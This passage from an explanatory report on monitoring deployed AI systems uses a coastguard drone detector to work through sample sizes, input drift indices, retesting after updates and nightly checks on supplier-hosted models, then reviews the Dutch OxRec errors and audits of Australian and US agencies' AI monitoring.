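Suppose the miss rate doubles from 1.2%, the figure from the tests, to 2.4%, which is over the coastguard's limit. The coastguard wants an 80% chance of noticing, with at most a 5% risk of a false warning if nothing has changed. The usual approximation for the number of confirmed cases is

n = [1.645 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₁ − p₀)²

where p₀ is the old miss rate and p₁ the new one. The multipliers 1.645 and 0.842 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. With p₀ = 0.012 and p₁ = 0.024, n is about 660. (An exact calculation, which allows for misses coming in whole numbers, gives about 710.)

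Only about 50 people come into view each year, so even if the coastguard learned of every one, collecting 660 cases would take 13 years. Adding 16 staged swimmers a month would raise the total to about 20 a month and shorten the wait to 33 months, but the coastguard would have renewed the detector's approval twice by then.

A sharp drop in reliability shows up much sooner. If the miss rate jumped to 12%, one month's 20 cases would include at least two misses 71% of the time, compared with 2.4% at the normal rate.

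The coastguard can also notice a slow decline earlier if it accepts more false warnings. If it responds whenever a year's 240 cases include five or more misses, it has a 68% chance of noticing a doubled miss rate within the year, and a 16% chance of a false warning if the miss rate has not changed. That trade-off seems worthwhile if the response is to add lookouts for a few weeks.

These figures assume that each outcome is known at once, but in many public services it is not. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a NIST report based on three workshops and a review of 87 papers, notes that true outcomes are often late, costly or unavailable. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) shows the effect of delay in a simulated decline in performance. With immediate outcomes, a monitor gave a warning shortly after performance began to fall.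 With outcomes a week late, the warning came several steps later in the simulation. With delays of months or years, which are realistic in mental health care, no warning came before the simulation ended.

### Watching the inputs instead

The drones send 2,000 images a day, so the coastguard can notice a change in the images within days. A common measure in financial services is the population stability index (PSI), which compares the share of cases in each category before and after:

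PSI = Σ (new share − old share) × ln(new share ÷ old share)

According to *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026), users typically treat an index above 0.2 as a significant shift. Suppose 60% of the test images showed calm water, 30% moderate waves and 10% rough water, and in winter the shares are 30%, 40% and 30%. The index is 0.46, well above that threshold. But if the detector works equally well in all three conditions, the shift does not make it less reliable.

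Suppose the share of swimmers in dark wetsuits rises from 5% to 20%. In the earlier example, this raised the miss rate from just under 2% to 6.4%. Only about 150 of the year's 730,000 images show a person, so the number showing a dark wetsuit rises from about 8 to 30. Even if a monitor could recognise every wetsuit, the index would be about 0.00004, which is too low to trigger a warning.

The same simulation of delayed outcomes included monitors that checked only the inputs. They gave occasional warnings before anything had changed, partly because they tested 22 features at every step. (If 22 independent checks each have a 5% chance of a false warning, there is a 68% chance of at least one false warning.) But they did not reliably detect the fall in precision, the share of positive predictions that were right, from 0.78 to below 0.70.

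Monitoring the outputs has similar limits. A sudden drop in the number of alarms is worth investigating, but it could mean a failing camera or fewer seals. Another method estimates errors from the model's confidence. If the detector's scores are calibrated, their sum over all silent images is the expected number of those images that show a person. For example, 700,000 silent images with an average score of 0.00001 should include about seven that show a person. This method doesn't require known outcomes, but it depends on the scores staying calibrated. If swimmers start hiding behind a new kind of float and the detector gives them scores near zero, the estimate will barely change. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* warns that such estimates become biased, usually towards optimism, when the relation between inputs and outcomes changes.

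Input monitoring is most useful for detecting equipment faults. The coastguard could moor a floating dummy at each station and record the score the detector gives it on every patrol. If one drone's scores start to fall while the others' hold steady, somebody should clean or replace its lens. This test can't show whether the detector still finds people in dark wetsuits.

### Deciding in advance when to step in

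Participants in the NIST workshops called for thresholds that trigger a review or a correction, and Rao and colleagues report that it was often unclear to them what should happen after a warning. The coastguard should settle this before deployment, for the same reason that it fixed its pass mark before the test: a manager who already relies on the detector will find reasons to wait for more data. It might adopt these rules:

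| Warning | Response |
|---|---|
| One confirmed miss | Review the images within a day and look for similar cases |
| Two misses among one month's 20 cases | Lookouts watch every picture again, alongside the detector, until somebody finds the cause |
| Five misses among a year's 240 cases | The same, and a new test with fresh volunteers |
| False alarms on more than 5% or fewer than 2% of images for a week | Check the cameras, the threshold and the model version that day |
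| A large change in waves, light or haze | Stage flights in the new conditions |
| Signs of tampering | Switch the detector off |

Only the last of these responses involves switching the detector off. A detector that misses 2.4% of people fails the requirement, but it is still better than lookouts who miss 7%, so switching it off would put more people in danger. Switching it off makes sense if nobody can trust its output or if false alarms keep the officers from their other work.

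The coastguard also needs a rule for going back to normal. A month without a miss is weak evidence of recovery, because one would occur 62% of the time even at a miss rate of 2.4%. Somebody should find the cause, fix it and repeat the relevant tests.

None of this works if the lookouts have left or lost their skill. Boban, in *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*, warns that automation can erode the skills of staff who serve as a safety backstop, and suggests measuring how long it takes to shut a system down completely. The coastguard can run one patrol day a month without the detector, with staged swimmers, to check whether the lookouts' 7% still holds, how quickly enough of them can reach their desks, and whether the screens they need still work.

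### Retesting after an update

An update may make the detector better on average but worse for some people. Suppose the coastguard plays its 1,000 recorded test scenes through a new version:

| | New version finds the person | New version misses the person |
|---|---|---|
| Old version found the person | 982 | 6 |
| Old version missed the person | 8 | 4 |

The drop in misses from 12 to 10 is weak evidence that the update is an improvement. The two versions differ on only 14 scenes, and the new one does better on eight of them. A coin tossed 14 times would come up heads at least eight times in about 40% of trials. The six new misses deserve more attention than the drop in the total. If five of them show children, the coastguard should refuse the update, or at least wait until the verification team has tested it on more scenes with children.

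Boban advises teams to retest after every change to the model, its data or the surrounding software. In Boban's example, a team reruns all its tests after a monthly update and 98% pass. That result is reassuring only if the failing 2% are the same minor problems as last time, so the team should list every case that used to pass and now fails.

Replaying old scenes takes little effort, but it can't test everything. If the update comes with a new camera, recordings from the old one can't replace new flights. The team should also add scenes that test what the update was meant to improve, and scenes that resemble recent misses but show different swimmers.

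The old scenes become less useful each time the supplier learns a result, and they may also stop resembling current patrols. The coastguard could replace a fifth of them each year and report results separately for old and new scenes. The old scenes allow a direct comparison between versions of the detector, and the new ones give a better idea of how it performs now.

### Models on a supplier's servers

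The coastguard runs its detector on its own computers, so it controls when the detector changes. But the agent that reads distress reports may rely on a language model on a supplier's servers. The supplier could replace the model, change its hidden instructions or tighten a safety filter without changing the product's name. Participants in the NIST workshops said that rapid vendor releases and poor visibility into outside applications hinder monitoring.

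A contract can fix the model version, require notice of any change and let the coastguard keep the old version while it tests the new one. Suppliers eventually retire old versions, so the coastguard should budget for regular retesting. It should also check for unannounced changes.

For example, it could send the agent 100 invented distress reports every night, in a copy of the system that cannot alert a station. If the agent normally gets 97% right, with independent errors, a warning set to sound at ten or more wrong answers would give a false alarm about once every three years. If accuracy fell to 90%, the warning would sound on about 55% of nights, so staff would probably learn of the problem within a day or two. A fall to 96% could go unnoticed for much longer. With a record like this, New York City could have told whether its business chatbot's answers varied by chance or because someone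 had changed the system.

However, the supplier receives these test reports and could train on them. Biometric Update's *GAO warns federal AI procurement is repeating the same mistakes* notes that White House guidance tells US agencies to evaluate purchased systems with data that the supplier cannot access. Test data for a hosted model meets this condition only until it is first used, unless the contract stops the supplier from keeping the inputs. The coastguard should therefore replace the nightly reports regularly and save a separate set for major updates.

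### A Dutch error that lasted seven years

In February 2026, the Dutch Justice and Security Inspectorate published *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* ("Risky use of algorithms"), an investigation of the tools that the probation service uses to estimate how likely someone is to reoffend. One of them, OxRec, is a statistical model fitted to data on Swedish prisoners from 2001 to 2009. Probation staff used it about 43,500 times a year and included its estimates in their advice to prosecutors and courts.

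The inspectors found that the software had contained errors since its launch in 2018. It applied the formula for prisoners to people who were not in prison, and vice versa. It also used the wrong number for drug problems, and the service had left out two of the model's original variables. To measure the combined effect, the inspectors ran all 2.9 million possible combinations of answers through the service's version and a correct one. The service's version put about 21% of combinations in the wrong risk category for general reoffending (14.4% too low and 6.7% too high) and about 6% for violent reoffending. The inspectorate uses the 21% as an estimate for real cases, but some combinations are more common than others, so the true share could be quite different.

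Because OxRec was wrong from the first day, a monitor that looked for changes since the launch would have found nothing. Somebody could have found the errors much more simply by calculating a few cases by hand with the public formulas and comparing the results with the software's. The inspectors found that the software's estimates were never exactly right, so a handful of cases would probably have been enough. The service had too few software tests to catch the errors.

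The service also did not periodically check OxRec's predictions against whether people reoffended. Before the launch, a validation study found an area under the curve of 0.68 in the Netherlands, compared with 0.75 in Sweden. OxRec predicts reoffending within two years, so by 2025 the service had several years of cases with known outcomes. It had not used them to retrain the model.

Human review was a weak safeguard. Staff could depart from OxRec's estimate if they gave reasons, but their final judgement matched it in 78% of cases. A training podcast had told them that their own judgement was as reliable as tossing a coin.

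The inspectorate warned the service's management in July 2025. It thought the service should suspend OxRec if it could not fix the errors quickly, but the service said this would seriously disrupt its work. The service paused OxRec on 12 February 2026, the day the report came out and about seven months after the warning. It said it had needed to prepare carefully to pause OxRec responsibly. A tested fallback would have made this preparation much shorter.

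### What auditors have found

The Australian National Audit Office examined the country's tax office, which was using 43 AI models of its own in May 2024. The auditors found no evidence of ongoing performance monitoring for the 14 models it had deployed since July 2023. They did find some monitoring of the models that check work-related expenses, but the monitoring reports gave no baseline, so readers could not tell what difference the models had made. The tax office planned to introduce agency-wide monitoring by December 2026.

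Without monitoring, the office had no regular way of finding out whether any of the models got worse.

*Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, notes that federal agencies reportedly more than doubled their use of AI from 2023 to 2024. According to Biometric Update, GAO found that agencies had struggled to evaluate AI systems continuously because the systems vary widely and can be hard to assess.

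Civilian agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put safeguards on high-impact AI, including monitoring for harmful effects. For its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop asked 28 agencies about their progress. The Department of Veterans Affairs said it had complied. It had filled in the required information for 90 deployed high-impact systems and had retired four others or moved them back to an earlier stage. NASA said its one high-impact system had proper safeguards, but its inventory listed both the monitoring procedures and the independent review as unfinished. The Department of Energy reclassified two systems as not high-impact, which exempted them from the requirements. Five departments, including Homeland Security, gave no comment and had not published an updated inventory.

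Agencies supply the information in these inventories themselves. The fields in the Veterans Affairs entries are filled in, but they do not show whether anyone has measured an error rate since deployment. To find out, an auditor could ask for the latest error rate, the number of confirmed cases used to calculate it and the date of the last fallback drill.
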